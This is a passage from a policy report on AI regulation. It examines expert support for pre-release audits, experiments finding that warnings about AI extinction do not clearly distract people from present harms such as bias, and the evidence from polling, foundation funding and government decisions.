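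- Assessing risks before release: between 70% and 86%.
- Having outsiders audit the model before release: between 62% and 87%.

Even for the risk where audits had the least support, 62% of the specialists expected them to help. Support for other measures varied more. For filtering a model's inputs and outputs, it ranged from 51% to 84%. Some variation is natural, because a filter can detect a request for a virus's genome more easily than a slightly unfair score for a job applicant.

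This weakens the practical case for a short list. Much of the work in an audit is finding qualified outsiders, giving them access to the model and protecting the developer's secrets. Once a law requires all that for weapons risks, adding a test for bias takes relatively little extra work. The FRONTIER Act would set up such audits but limit them to catastrophic risk.

However, the specialists were making predictions, and the survey asked them to assume, generously, that the measures were legally required, well executed and overseen by competent regulators. Only 8% of them worked in industry, where people might have said more about cost. The results support adding discrimination and threats to democracy to an audit, but Uuk and colleagues didn't ask about job loss or pollution, the harms that are hardest to find in a single model.

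### Whether fear of extinction reduces concern about present harms

In June 2023, weeks after leading researchers and executives signed a statement about the risk of extinction, an editorial in the journal *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public assesses risk, discusses the editorial as an example of critics wanting to set the subject aside. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords later warned that exaggerated fears for human survival must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers.

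Worry about one danger of a technology could distract people from its other dangers, because attention is limited, or it could make people more suspicious of them. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people, that tested which happens. The first and third sampled Americans, and the second sampled equal numbers of Americans and Britons.

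Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. One read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

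As expected, headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points.

In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which critics could cite as evidence of distraction. But running many tests produces some effects by luck, and after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.051, where the limit is 0.05). The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found no such fall. A small distraction effect remains possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

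In these brief experiments, participants gave their answers after reading five headlines. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) describes how warnings from current and former Anthropic employees led to wide media coverage in September 2026 of the chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Weeks of such coverage might affect people differently. The headlines were also about threats to the whole species, whereas frontier laws cover harms starting at around 50 deaths. The experiments therefore didn't test whether debating those laws makes people care less about bias.

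### What the public worries about

The experiments also measured public opinion. Whether or not they had seen the headlines, participants thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They thought both kinds of harm would be about equally serious if they happened. Their most pressing worries included bias, misinformation and job losses. American frontier AI laws leave out most of these.

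Yet many people also want governments to act on extinction risk. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters in July 2023, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

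These findings are compatible because a voter can agree with the statement and still want the government to deal with jobs first. When pollsters ask about one danger at a time, people tend to support acting on each, so the results are little help to a legislator deciding what to include in a bill. It would be more useful to ask people to divide a fixed budget among weapons, jobs, discrimination and the rest. Opinion may also have changed since these surveys, which predate the labour market figures and the serious AI security incidents of 2026.

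### Whether institutions divert money and time

A person can be very concerned about both extinction and bias, but money and legislative time are limited, and a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose its subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's results. It says the results count against a simple version of the distraction claim but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review contrasts them with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

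Early funding evidence doesn't suggest that concern about catastrophe diverted money from work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after warnings about extinction had made front-page news, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work that mostly concerned present harms. But ChatGPT had made every kind of AI work more fashionable. Funding for work on bias might have grown faster still without the extinction warnings, and a few grants are too little evidence to tell.

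Government documents could provide a better test. *Worldwide AI ethics*, a review of 200 guidelines, sorted them by whether they dealt with present problems, possible future ones or both. Sorting laws and budgets from before and after spring 2023 in the same way would show whether attention to present harms declined, although it would still be hard to prove why.

Government decisions offer mixed evidence that concern about catastrophe crowds out other harms. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and displaced workers as well as weapons, so the recent alarm about extinction had not pushed those issues out. Britain's AI Security Institute fits the critics' argument better, because it stopped working on bias. But it still works on fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms, so fear of a distant catastrophe can't fully explain why it dropped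 bias.

California legislators passed both SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk, and the No Robo Bosses Act, which addresses automated decisions about workers, in the same year. Governor Newsom vetoed the second, but none of his stated reasons concerned catastrophic risk.
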